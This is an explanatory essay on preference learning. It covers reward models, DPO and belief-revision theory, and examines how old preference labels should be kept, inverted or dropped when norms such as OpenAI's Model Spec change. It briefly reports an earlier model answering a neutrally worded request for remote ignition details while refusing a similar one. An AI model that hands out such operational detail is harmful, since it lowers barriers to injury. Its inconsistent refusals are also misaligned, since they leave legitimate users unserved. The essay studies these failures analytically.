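# Which learned preferences should invert and which should vanish when values change

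## How models learn preferences and how the norms behind them change

Preference learning is a late stage in the training of a language model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response somebody judged better, and train the model to produce responses like the better one more often. Each judgement rests on a norm, a rule or value by which people judge responses. The recorded judgements do not change when people revise their norms.

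Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One response gives the steps as a numbered list, with a heading and key words in bold. The other gives the same steps in three plain sentences. Until October 2026, the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, had an item headed "Use Markdown" (Markdown is a set of typed symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists). An annotator who followed that rule would have marked the formatted response as better. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that on 29 October OpenAI published a version without the rule and left such details to the user's preferences. An annotator's mark from September would still be in the data, even though the rule behind it had been removed.

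### From judgements to scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a winner (the response labeled "better") and a loser (the response labeled "worse"). *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) describes the usual way of making one. The developer first fine-tunes a model on examples of good responses. In the original procedure, that model then writes two responses to each prompt, and one or more raters say which they prefer. If several raters vote, the majority's choice becomes the winner. Ideally, the dataset would also record the share of raters who voted for it, but as of 2024 the vast majority of datasets used a single rater or released only the aggregate verdict, which doesn't show whether the vote was narrow or unanimous.

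The standard record of prompt, winner and loser also leaves out the rater's reason for the choice. The rater may have chosen the winner because it was accurate, because it was polite, or because the guidelines prohibited something in the loser. When a guideline changes, nobody can search the data for the pairs that depended on it, so a person or a program has to judge the responses again.

OpenAI's examples show how directly a preference label can depend on a norm. Many principles in the Model Spec come with a prompt, a compliant response and a violation, the same structure as a preference pair. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reproduces one in which a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response starts on the plan, while the violation starts with ethical questions that the user ought to consider first. OpenAI lists the example under assuming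 good intentions and not being judgmental. A developer who thought that a chatbot should raise the ethics of tobacco first would swap the two labels without changing either response.

To train on labels, developers need to connect them to numbers, and the standard connection is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score $r$, the reward, and assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

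$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these chances, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

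A reward model is a network that produces these scores. Its developer trains it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry, which means minimising, on average over all pairs of a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ for a prompt $x$,

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

If the two scores are equal, the loss on that pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss shrinks towards zero as the winner's score rises further above the loser's, and it grows roughly linearly with the gap when the loser scores higher.

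### The penalty for leaving the reference model

With a reward model in hand, a developer can apply reinforcement learning: the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores. Left to run freely, this tends to find odd text that scores well and that no rater would have liked. So the developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtracts a charge for moving away from it. The language model $\pi$ then earns, for each response $y$,

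$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to that point, and lowering it enough lets the reward dominate.

The best possible model under this scheme has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

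The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for the response by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities of all responses to the prompt add up to one. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all responses.

The proof is short. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and put this into the penalised reward above. The reference model drops out. Averaged over the model's own responses, what remains is

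$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, so the average is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Two consequences matter for anyone who later wants to change a preference. A response to which the reference model gives no probability keeps none, whatever its reward, since the formula only multiplies. And the reference model's own leanings survive in the result. Chen and colleagues put this as a ratio. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the winner, the labels report that share truthfully, and Bradley–Terry holds, then

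$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model makes the loser four times as probable as the winner, and 80% of raters prefer the winner. Perfect training with $\beta = 1$ makes the two equally probable. With $\beta = 0.5$, the winner becomes four times as probable as the loser. With $\beta = 2$, the loser is still twice as probable as the winner, even with perfect training.

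### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning needs a separate reward model and a lot of text sampled during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither. It follows from the formula for the optimum in three steps.

1. Write the reward in terms of the optimal model, as in the proof above: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$.
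2. Subtract the loser's reward from the winner's. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. This is fortunate, because computing it would mean summing over every possible response.
3. Put the difference into the reward-model loss, with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$.

The result is a loss that a developer can compute from the pairs and the two models alone. Let $\Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ stand for the distance that a response's log-probability has moved from the reference model. Then

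$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

A margin is the difference between the rewards of two responses. DPO treats a response's reward as $\beta$ times the change in its log-probability from the reference model, so the quantity inside the outer brackets is the margin between the winner and the loser.

The margin measures how far training has shifted the model toward the winner relative to its frozen copy, not which response the model is more likely to produce. When training starts, the model and its copy are identical, so the margin is zero on every pair, even where the model already gives the winner a much higher probability. If the loser starts out four times as probable as the winner, and training doubles the winner's probability while the loser's stays the same, the margin is positive but the model is still twice as likely to produce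 the loser. The cancellation in step 2 also removes any record of whether either response is good in itself.

This algebra describes a perfectly trained model, and real models fall well short of it. Chen and colleagues took four openly available models that had gone through DPO or reinforcement learning and counted how often each gave the winner at least as much probability as the loser. Zephyr-7B-DPO did so on 42% of pairs in one validation set, whereas perfect optimisation would have reached 99%, taking the median over a range of values for $\beta$. Part of the gap arises because winners tend to be longer and long responses have lower probabilities, but correcting for length only raised the figure to 54%, against an ideal of 98%. Across the four models the shortfall ran from 19 to 59 percentage points. These models are small and now old, so the numbers may not carry over to current systems,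 but an equation for the optimum is still poor evidence of what a given training run did to a given preference.

### Why labels go out of date

Neither the file of preference pairs nor the trained model's weights change when a regulator issues a rule, a company redrafts its policy (its written set of norms for a model), or a data team gives its annotators a new handbook. *The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2025) calls what is left in the weights a "digital fossil" of the values that held at the time of training. Its example is a user who describes severe anxiety and asks how to start feeling better. Under the old policy, the model declines to discuss mental health and refers the user to a professional. Under the new one, it suggests breathing exercises and talking to friends, and recommends a professional if the anxiety persists. Both responses are model outputs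 that no annotator compared, but an annotator would have had to prefer the refusal under the old policy and the advice under the new one.

Sen Sharma and colleagues, who work with a dataset of more than 70,000 samples, consider it too expensive to collect fresh labels after every such change. Their method, TRACE, instead uses a program to sort the old preference pairs according to the new policy.

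Company policy is the easiest kind of norm to watch change, because OpenAI publishes the Model Spec with its history. The first version dates from May 2024, and 日本時事新聞 counts the October 2026 text as the eighth. OpenAI attributes most revisions to public feedback, problems that staff notice in testing, changes in higher-level policy, and new products. Some advice also becomes unnecessary. The Spec used to tell models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, but newer models learn to do this in training without being told. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August 2026 the company removed guidance written for models that predate its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering.

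The October revision went further and rearranged the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's reason, given in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, was that models which take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Much of the revision only moves existing material, such as the old chapter on whose instructions take priority, which now sits under faithfulness to human intent. But some changes could alter the verdict on an old pair.

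The retirement of most style rules is the clearest of them. Another concerns side effects, such as costs or harm to third parties that a model causes while carrying out a task. The rule on limiting and reporting them was at "root" level, where no instruction in a conversation can override it. It is now at "user" level, where an explicit instruction from the user can. A response that accepted a side effect because the user had expressly allowed it might have lost under the August text but could win under the October one. It is hard to say how often that would happen. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions line by line, regrets the move in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), but he passes on an AI model's opinion that it changes nothing in practice, given what users could already do.

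Old data is harder to adapt to a new example about memory. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. Placing the order immediately is a violation because it ignores the earlier request, and refusing is also a violation because it gives that request too much weight. The compliant response asks whether this is a deliberate exception. If an old pair contained only the order and the refusal, swapping its labels would not fix it, because both responses are violations.

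Many norms stayed the same. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes that the model should still approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side, and Mowshowitz found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. If so, most labels that followed the August text should stand, and the hard part is finding the minority that should not. People can also disagree about which labels belong in that minority. OpenAI retired "Love humanity" and "Be curious" as style guidance, but Mowshowitz does not regard them as matters of style. On that reading, a pair that the warmer response won deserves more thought than the pair about the shirt.

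Model behaviour lags behind these revisions. OpenAI tries to write the Spec up to three months ahead of current behaviour, and lists lagging training among the reasons why its models do not fully match the text. It also reports that older models' compliance scores are slightly lower because it measures them against newer policies. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the October revision OpenAI again conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and said that it was testing new training methods. The Spec deliberately omits training recipes, so its history shows how the norms changed but not which old preference pairs OpenAI relabelled, dropped or kept.

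Any developer in this position has to decide whether each old preference still stands, reverses, loses its basis, or is now a choice between two unacceptable responses. The developer then has to train the model to reflect that decision, and the effect of that training on the weights is much less clear. The model might learn the opposite of its old preference, or it might learn to avoid both responses. Do those two kinds of training leave the model in different states, and could anyone tell them apart from its behavior?

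## Four outcomes for a pair of responses when a norm changes

A preference label only compares two responses, so it doesn't show whether either is good. To find out how a new norm affects the pair, someone has to ignore the label and judge separately whether each response is an acceptable reply to the prompt. These two yes-or-no judgments have four possible outcomes.

| | Old loser unacceptable | Old loser acceptable |
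|---|---|---|
| **Old winner acceptable** | Keep | Lapse |
| **Old winner unacceptable** | Both rejected | Inversion |

Sen Sharma and colleagues wrote an old and a new policy to test TRACE, and these make it easy to construct example pairs for three of the cells. Both policies have the same rule against helping with financial crime. Suppose a user asked for a text message that would trick pensioners into sharing their bank details, and a refusal was preferred to the message. That label is still correct under the new policy, so the outcome is keep.

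The old policy on personal attacks required the model to avoid insulting or demeaning anybody. The new policy makes it a "critical evaluator" that gives sharp, even confrontational feedback when a user asks for criticism. For example, when a user asked for a critique of a short story, raters used to prefer a reply that said something kind about every page to one that called the plot lazy. Now the kind reply fails and the blunt one passes, so the preference has inverted.

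The old and new public health policies both forbid specific medical advice, but the new one also forbids describing homeopathic remedies. Someone asks what to take for hay fever. The response preferred under the old policy recommends seeing a pharmacist and describes some homeopathic remedies. The rejected response names a drug and a dose. The new policy rules out both responses.

The shirt with the wine stain fills the last cell: without the formatting rule, both answers are acceptable, and the preference lapses.

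The table shows only where a pair ends up. The winner may have been the better of two good replies or the less bad of two bad ones, and the label is the same in both cases. If both replies were bad all along, the pair belongs under "both rejected" even though no norm has changed. Calling any of these outcomes a change therefore requires also judging both responses under the old norm. TRACE uses only three groups because Sen Sharma and colleagues put lapsed pairs in with the kept ones, reasoning that lapsed pairs carry no new preference signal.

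### Why a wrong winner does not make the loser right

The shortcut that the table guards against is an argument with a missing premise. With W for the old winner and L for the old loser, the full version goes like this:

1. Under the old norm, W was better than L.
2. Under the new norm, W is unacceptable.
3. At least one of W and L is acceptable.
4. So L is acceptable.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is unnecessary because the conclusion follows from the second and third. People who reason this way rarely state the third premise. Sen Sharma and colleagues call the mistake the False Dichotomy Problem.

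Whether a response is acceptable doesn't depend on the other response in the pair. Premise 3 probably seems natural because winning does depend on it. Every pair has exactly one winner, so if W stops winning, L must win.

Traditional logic calls this the difference between contradictories and contraries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997) defines two statements as contradictories if they cannot both be true and cannot both be false, and as contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false. "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting" are contradictories. "He is happy" and "He is sad", an example from the same encyclopedia's *Contradiction* (2006), are contraries because he may be neither.

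"W is the one right reply" and "L is the one right reply" are also contraries, because a third reply may be the right one. The shortcut treats them as contradictories, but premise 3 strictly requires slightly less. It allows both responses to be acceptable and excludes only the case in which both fail. Logicians call statements related in this way subcontraries. So the argument is safe wherever a double rejection is impossible, even if a lapse is possible.

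To rule out a double rejection, the two responses must cover every option, and the norm must permit at least one. A hypothetical test in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) nearly meets these conditions. A community group has promised a free workshop for four people. It could instead run a different one for seven, but it can run only one this week, and the model must answer A or B. If keeping the promise is the wrong recommendation, breaking it is the right one, unless running no workshop also counts as an option.

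Ordinary prompts are not like this, because a model can write an enormous number of different replies. If a new policy makes it wrong to turn away the user with severe anxiety, then some reply other than a refusal must be right. The old loser may still be wrong, because it is only one of the many replies that aren't refusals, and it might be the one that recommended whisky.

Showing raters the pair again and making them pick doesn't help either, because a forced comparison always yields a winner. In this it resembles a choice function in the formal theory of choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes as selecting at least one item from any non-empty menu. The entry also describes a visitor who would normally stay for tea but goes home when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. A form with boxes only for tea and cocaine cannot record that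 response, so raters need a third box for "neither", the outside option.

The table judges each response separately, which assumes that whether a response is acceptable doesn't depend on the alternative. The tea example also violates this assumption, because nothing was wrong with the tea and the visitor turned it down because of what the friend offered with it. The assumption seems fairly safe for chatbots, whose users usually see one reply and never the rejected draft. It is less safe when "acceptable" means "good enough, given what else the model could have written".

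### Rankings and thresholds

Some norms rank responses, and others set a threshold. "Shorter is better" ranks any two replies of different lengths without ruling out either. "No more than 100 words" rules out some replies and does not rank the rest. Reversing a ranking does not always produce inversions, and tightening a threshold does not always produce double rejections. Each result requires conditions that policies often fail to meet.

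Take thresholds first. Let $v(y)$ measure how much of some quality a response has, and suppose that raters chose the winner because it had more, so that $v(W) > v(L)$. A threshold norm accepts a response when $v(y) \geq t$. There are three places for $t$:

- If $t \leq v(L)$, both responses pass.
- If $v(L) < t \leq v(W)$, only the winner passes.
- If $t > v(W)$, neither passes.

An inversion would need $v(W) < t \leq v(L)$, which contradicts the starting assumption. So moving a threshold up or down can never invert a pair, as long as the threshold applies to the quality for which the winner won, and in the same direction.

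A tighter threshold does not always reject both responses. If the winner in the hay fever pair recommended a pharmacist and never mentioned homeopathy, the label would stand even though the new rule is just as strict. Sen Sharma and colleagues mark the whole public health rule "Punished", their word for double rejection, but that describes the aim of the change. Each pair still has to be judged separately, as it is in their method.

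A threshold on a different quality can also invert a pair. Suppose raters preferred a thorough 400-word answer to a thinner 80-word one, and the developer then sets a limit of 100 words. The preference inverts because only the shorter answer is now acceptable.

The old loser in that example had always been acceptable. This matters because many safety policies are lists of prohibitions, and a response is acceptable under such a list if it breaks none of them. A loser that broke an old rule still breaks it after the developer adds new ones, so new prohibitions alone can never invert a pair whose loser was already unacceptable. To invert such a pair, the policy has to become stricter about something the winner does and more lenient about something the loser does.

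The anxiety example shows how easy this is to overlook. Sen Sharma and colleagues write that the new policy "enables" constructive advice. If the policy only permits the advice, the old refusal is still acceptable and the pair lapses. The pair inverts only if the policy also makes refusing wrong. The choice between "may" and "must" in the policy could decide how thousands of pairs are treated.

Reversed rankings have the opposite weakness. If longer used to be better and shorter is better now, every pair of unequal length inverts, but the response that now ranks higher may still be unacceptable. The rule on personal attacks is a good test because Sen Sharma and colleagues call it "Inverted". Under this rule, feedback should be confrontational "but not hateful". An old pair might contain gentle praise, which was preferred, and plain abuse. The praise now fails because the user asked for criticism,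 and the abuse still fails because it is hateful. A pair will invert only if the rejected response was confrontational without being hateful.

A threshold can also apply to the gap between two options. Preference theorists use one when they count A as better than B only if $u(A) - u(B) > \delta$, where $u$ is a numerical value and $\delta$ is the smallest difference anyone can notice. Similarly, under the target policy in the workshop example, the group should break its promise only if the other workshop serves at least three more people. The promised workshop serves four people and the other serves seven, so lowering the required gap from four to three would invert the choice, from the promised workshop to the larger one. Double rejection never arises, because the model has to answer A or B.

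A developer who reads only the list of policy changes could easily predict the wrong outcome, because the outcome also depends on why the winning response was preferred and how each response would be judged under the new rules.

### One label, several reasons

Raters usually have more than one reason for a choice, and in most cases only one of those reasons goes out of date. In a variant of the stained shirt example, the plain reply warns against hot water and the formatted one doesn't. Raters give two points for formatting and one for the warning, so the formatted reply wins two to one. When the developer drops the formatting rule, the plain reply wins one to zero.

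The developer withdrew a norm favoring formatted text but did not decide that plain text was better. The preference reversed because the formatted reply lacked a warning, a weaker reason that had already favored the plain reply. If the missing warning makes the formatted reply unacceptable, this is a full inversion. Otherwise, both replies are acceptable and only their order has changed.

The same decision affects other pairs differently. If the formatted reply had included the warning and the plain one had omitted it, the formatted reply would still win. If both had included it, they would tie. The label in the dataset is the same in all of these cases.

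Philosophers call a preference in one respect a partial preference and the overall verdict a total preference. One way to get a total preference from partial ones is to add up points, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this requires strong assumptions about the independence of the reasons. In 1986 Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause showed that no rule using only the order in each respect can satisfy four plausible-looking conditions and also always produce a complete and consistent overall ranking.

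Some researchers doubt that people form partial preferences before an overall one. They think people construct an overall preference when asked for it, and that the wording and setting of the question influence the result. If that is true of raters, there may never have been a fixed set of reasons behind an old label. A developer then can't update the label by removing the reason that has expired, and needs to have the pair judged again.

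### Bad and worse

Both responses can violate a new policy while one is clearly less bad. Suppose the losing reply about hay fever recommends a dangerous overdose. The new policy forbids both that advice and the other reply's description of homeopathic remedies, but hardly anyone would think the two equally bad. The table puts the pair under "both rejected" and doesn't record that difference.

A rater who gives only yes-or-no verdicts cannot say which of two bad options is worse. In 1982 Johan van Benthem proposed defining "better" through "good", so that one option is better than another if, when the two are compared, it is good and the other is not. A parallel definition uses "bad". Neither definition yields a preference when both options are bad and neither is good, so the rater needs degrees of goodness or badness to rank them.

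There is a decent case for keeping the comparison, because models sometimes break rules and it is better if they break them mildly. But a comparison alone doesn't show whether the winner is acceptable. "Homeopathy over overdose" looks like any other preference pair, even though the winner is forbidden. It seems sensible to record both how bad each response is and whether it is acceptable, and not to use either as a substitute for the other.

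The lapse cell has the same gap. Two replies can both be acceptable while one is still better for reasons unrelated to the changed norm. The expired norm then no longer supports the old preference, but other norms may.

### When a third response displaces both

For years, OpenAI trained its models roughly as if refusing and complying were contradictories. Depending on what the user seemed to intend, the model learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe what went wrong and what OpenAI did instead. They gave o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic compound remotely. It fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded slightly more sinister.

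Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is to judge the reply rather than the user's apparent intent. The model first learns to choose among three kinds of response. It answers harmless questions directly. If a policy restricts the content but doesn't ban it, the model gives high-level guidance without operational detail, called a "safe completion". If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why, and suggests something constructive.

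Reinforcement learning then refines this with a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here $s$ is safety, with intermediate values for borderline or minor violations, and $h$ is helpfulness, including indirect help such as a well-explained refusal or a useful alternative. Suppose a dangerous answer scores $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, a curt refusal $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, and a careful overview $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6. The refusal still beats the dangerous answer, as it did under the old training, but it now scores far below the careful overview, which wasn't in the old pair.

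OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing at the same time. The test used to be whether a prompt sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, and it is now "meaningful facilitation", meaning whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model may now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. It should still politely refuse a user who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if they ask only for general information.

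What would this do to old preference pairs? It depends on the pair:

- A refusal that beat detailed criminal instructions is still the safer of the two, so on safety alone the label stands.
- A refusal that beat a broad overview of car theft has lost its basis, because the overview is now allowed. On the new reward the overview would probably win.
- If raters had preferred the full answer to the neutrally worded pyrotechnics question, the pair would invert, since the full answer is now unsafe and a refusal is not.

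The outcome for the detailed-instructions pair depends on what "acceptable" means. If it means "within the safety policy", the outcome is keep. If it means "a reply that the developer wants the model to give", the curt refusal fails too, and the outcome is both rejected. The first reading seems better, because the refusal breaks no rule. But as with the visitor's tea, a better alternative has displaced the refusal, although the refusal itself has not changed. A developer who keeps the label and looks no further will go on training the model towards the refusal.

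The evidence that the new approach works is fairly good. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on the rest. Yuan and colleagues also report that its failures were less severe and its safe replies more helpful. Given the matched training, these differences very likely come from the method. But the researchers used a new reward and did not relabel old pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether swapping or dropping the old refusal labels would have worked as well.

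The reply that displaces the old winner can also be a refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that makes refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing when the model refuses. In this case, the old winner was already the right kind of response and only needed improvement.

### Theories of preference change

Philosophers and logicians had worked on changes of this sort long before anyone trained a chatbot. The dominant theory of changing beliefs is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences $K$ that includes everything the sentences imply. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out, three operations change the set. Contraction, $K \div p$, removes a sentence $p$ along with enough others that $K$ no longer implies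 it. Expansion, $K + p$, adds a sentence and removes nothing. Revision, $K * p$, adds a sentence and keeps the set consistent. The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

To start believing $p$, first stop believing its negation, then add $p$.

In 1995 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson adapted this framework to preferences and distinguished four kinds of change. In revision, someone comes to hold that A is better than B, and in contraction, they stop holding it. Addition brings an alternative into consideration, and subtraction takes one out. Inversion seems to correspond to revision, lapse to contraction, and the rejection of both responses to the subtraction of both alternatives.

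Inversion corresponds quite well to revision. Alechina, Liu and Logan's *Efficient minimal preference change* allows four relations between two options: better, worse, equal and incomparable. At most one can hold, and possibly none does. Removing "W is better than L" therefore doesn't produce "L is better than W". That takes a second step, as in the Levi identity. The False Dichotomy Problem is in effect taking both steps when the new norm justifies only the first.

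Revision is only a loose match for inversion, though, because revision only produces a comparison, while inversion also requires the old loser to be acceptable. Revision can also mean giving up other comparisons. In an example from Alechina and colleagues, Alice ranks apples above pears, pears above oranges and oranges above bananas, and then decides that she prefers bananas to apples. Deleting "apples beat bananas" isn't enough, because it still follows by way of pears and by way of oranges. She also has to give up at least one comparison in each of those chains, which makes at least three in all. If a developer had ranked four replies to one prompt and reversed only the label comparing the top and bottom ones, the data would contain a cycle that no set of reward scores could satisfy.

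Even then the new order may not be settled. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, imagines a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. Bangladeshi could now come first, second or last. Grüne-Yanoff argues for changing no more than necessary. If the diner ranks all three, this rules out putting Bangladeshi second, which would reverse every comparison, but it allows either first or last. One of his reasons is that a preference can preserve the result of past reasoning after the person has forgotten the reasons. The same is true of old labels in preference data, which is an argument for keeping a label until somebody finds a reason against it.

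Lapse resembles contraction, but usually the norm should be contracted rather than the preference. Suppose the formatted reply was also more accurate. Contracting by "the formatted reply is better" would also require giving up the accuracy norm, which supports the same conclusion. Withdrawing only the formatting rule leaves the accuracy norm in place, so the preference may survive. Having no view also differs from judging two replies equal. In the system of Alechina and colleagues, "equal" is itself a preference, so adopting it is a revision. OpenAI left formatting to the user, which is closer to having no general view.

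A norm removed by contraction may later come back. According to recovery, a much-disputed AGM principle, removing a belief and then restoring it brings back everything lost with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, discovers that the book is a novel, and gives up the belief that she had a child. A reliable source then confirms that she had one, but this gives the reader no reason to believe again that she had a son and a daughter. Likewise, a developer who withdraws a detailed formatting guide and later decides that some structure helps has no reason to reinstate every label that the old guide produced.

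The match between double rejection and subtraction is the weakest. Subtracting both responses removes the preference between them, but people can drop an option without disapproving of it. Rejection is a judgement about the response, and it should still hold if the response turns up again. Subtraction also erases the difference between bad and worse, and it leaves nothing to choose. A developer who wants the model to reply will therefore usually need Hansson's addition as well, to introduce either a safe completion or the question about whether the lava cake is a deliberate exception.

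A developer cannot simply perform subtraction on a language model, either. The formula for the optimum implies that even perfect training leaves some probability on any response the reference model could produce, however low its finite reward. The logical theories take success as a postulate, so after contraction by $p$ the belief is gone, unless $p$ is a logical truth, and after revision by $p$ it is present. A developer has to train the model and then measure whether the change took place.

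## What a reward model can record about each outcome

After a preference inverts, a retrained reward model should score the old loser above the old winner, and a developer can check this by comparing the two scores. If both responses are unacceptable under the new norm, the same comparison may show no change.

### The missing zero

Take any reward $r$ and add a number $c(x)$ to it, which may differ between prompts but is the same for every response to one prompt. Call the result $r'$. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

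$$\sigma\big(r'(A) - r'(B)\big) = \sigma\big(r(A) + c(x) - r(B) - c(x)\big) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged, and so leaves the training loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on those probabilities. Conversely, if two reward functions give the same probability for every pair, their reward differences must match, because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, so the functions can differ only by a constant for each prompt. Comparisons therefore determine the rewards for a prompt only up to an unknown constant, no matter how many are collected. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model's "zero level is arbitrary for each prompt".

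Suppose the old winner and loser had rewards of 1 and 0, and the new policy makes both much worse, at −2 and −3. The old winner's chance of beating the old loser stays at 73%, so someone who saw only comparisons could not detect the change.

An inversion has to change the sign of the margin, since an acceptable response should outscore an unacceptable one. (How far the change spreads to other pairs is an empirical question.) But a change of sign doesn't prove an inversion, because the sign also changes in a lapse if some weaker reason favours the old loser, and in a double rejection if the old loser is now the less bad of the two.

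All this concerns the loss, but a trained network still has to output some number, and in practice the general level of its scores for a prompt isn't random. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models to score responses to 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each model, they kept the top-scoring 30% of responses across all prompts. These had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, against 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. By the algebra above, this changes no comparison within a prompt, but selecting by the new scores lowered the average rating for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The drop was at least 0.15 points for each of the three models trained only on comparisons.

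So the level carried some information about quality, presumably because features that mark a good response to one prompt also mark good responses to others. This is useful, but a developer can't rely on it after a change of policy, because nothing in the loss lowers the level when both responses to a prompt become unacceptable.

### The same gap in DPO

The DPO loss depends on $\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$, where $\Delta(y)$ is the change in a response's log-probability from the reference model. Adding the same number to both terms doesn't change the loss. For example, the loss on a pair is the same whether training makes both responses a hundred times less likely or leaves their probabilities unchanged.

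Most methods related to DPO share this property. *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) gives a general form that covers most of them, in which the loss for a pair depends on the model being trained only through $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$.

A language model's probabilities must add up to one, a constraint that a reward model doesn't face. The language model can't make every response less likely, so any probability that leaves the pair goes to other responses, and the loss on the pair doesn't influence which ones. The constraint also gives DPO's reward, $\beta\Delta(y)$, a definite zero, where the response is exactly as likely as it was under the reference model. That zero doesn't help here, because some response is always at or above it, even if every response to the prompt is unacceptable.

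Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the reference model also depends only on the differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Subtracting ten from the reward of every response to a prompt shrinks $Z(x)$ by the same factor as each term in it, so the optimal model is unchanged. A low reward affects what the model writes only if some other response has a higher one. A developer who wants to teach a double rejection through comparisons therefore needs a third response that is preferred to both. The alternative is a method such as negative preference optimization, which lowers a response's probability without comparing it to a better one.

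Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) use an abstention as the third response in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They gave language models questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and ten passages to answer from. They removed the passage with the answer in half of the cases. In those cases, a reply that the context is insufficient beats any attempt to answer, and two attempts tie. They discarded ties, so their data doesn't record which of two fabricated answers is worse. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a usable pair.

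This works because the abstention gets a score like any other response, and any response that scores lower fails. But the developer has to know that abstaining is acceptable. In the anxiety example, the new policy might prohibit the refusal.

### How best-of-N returns the least bad response

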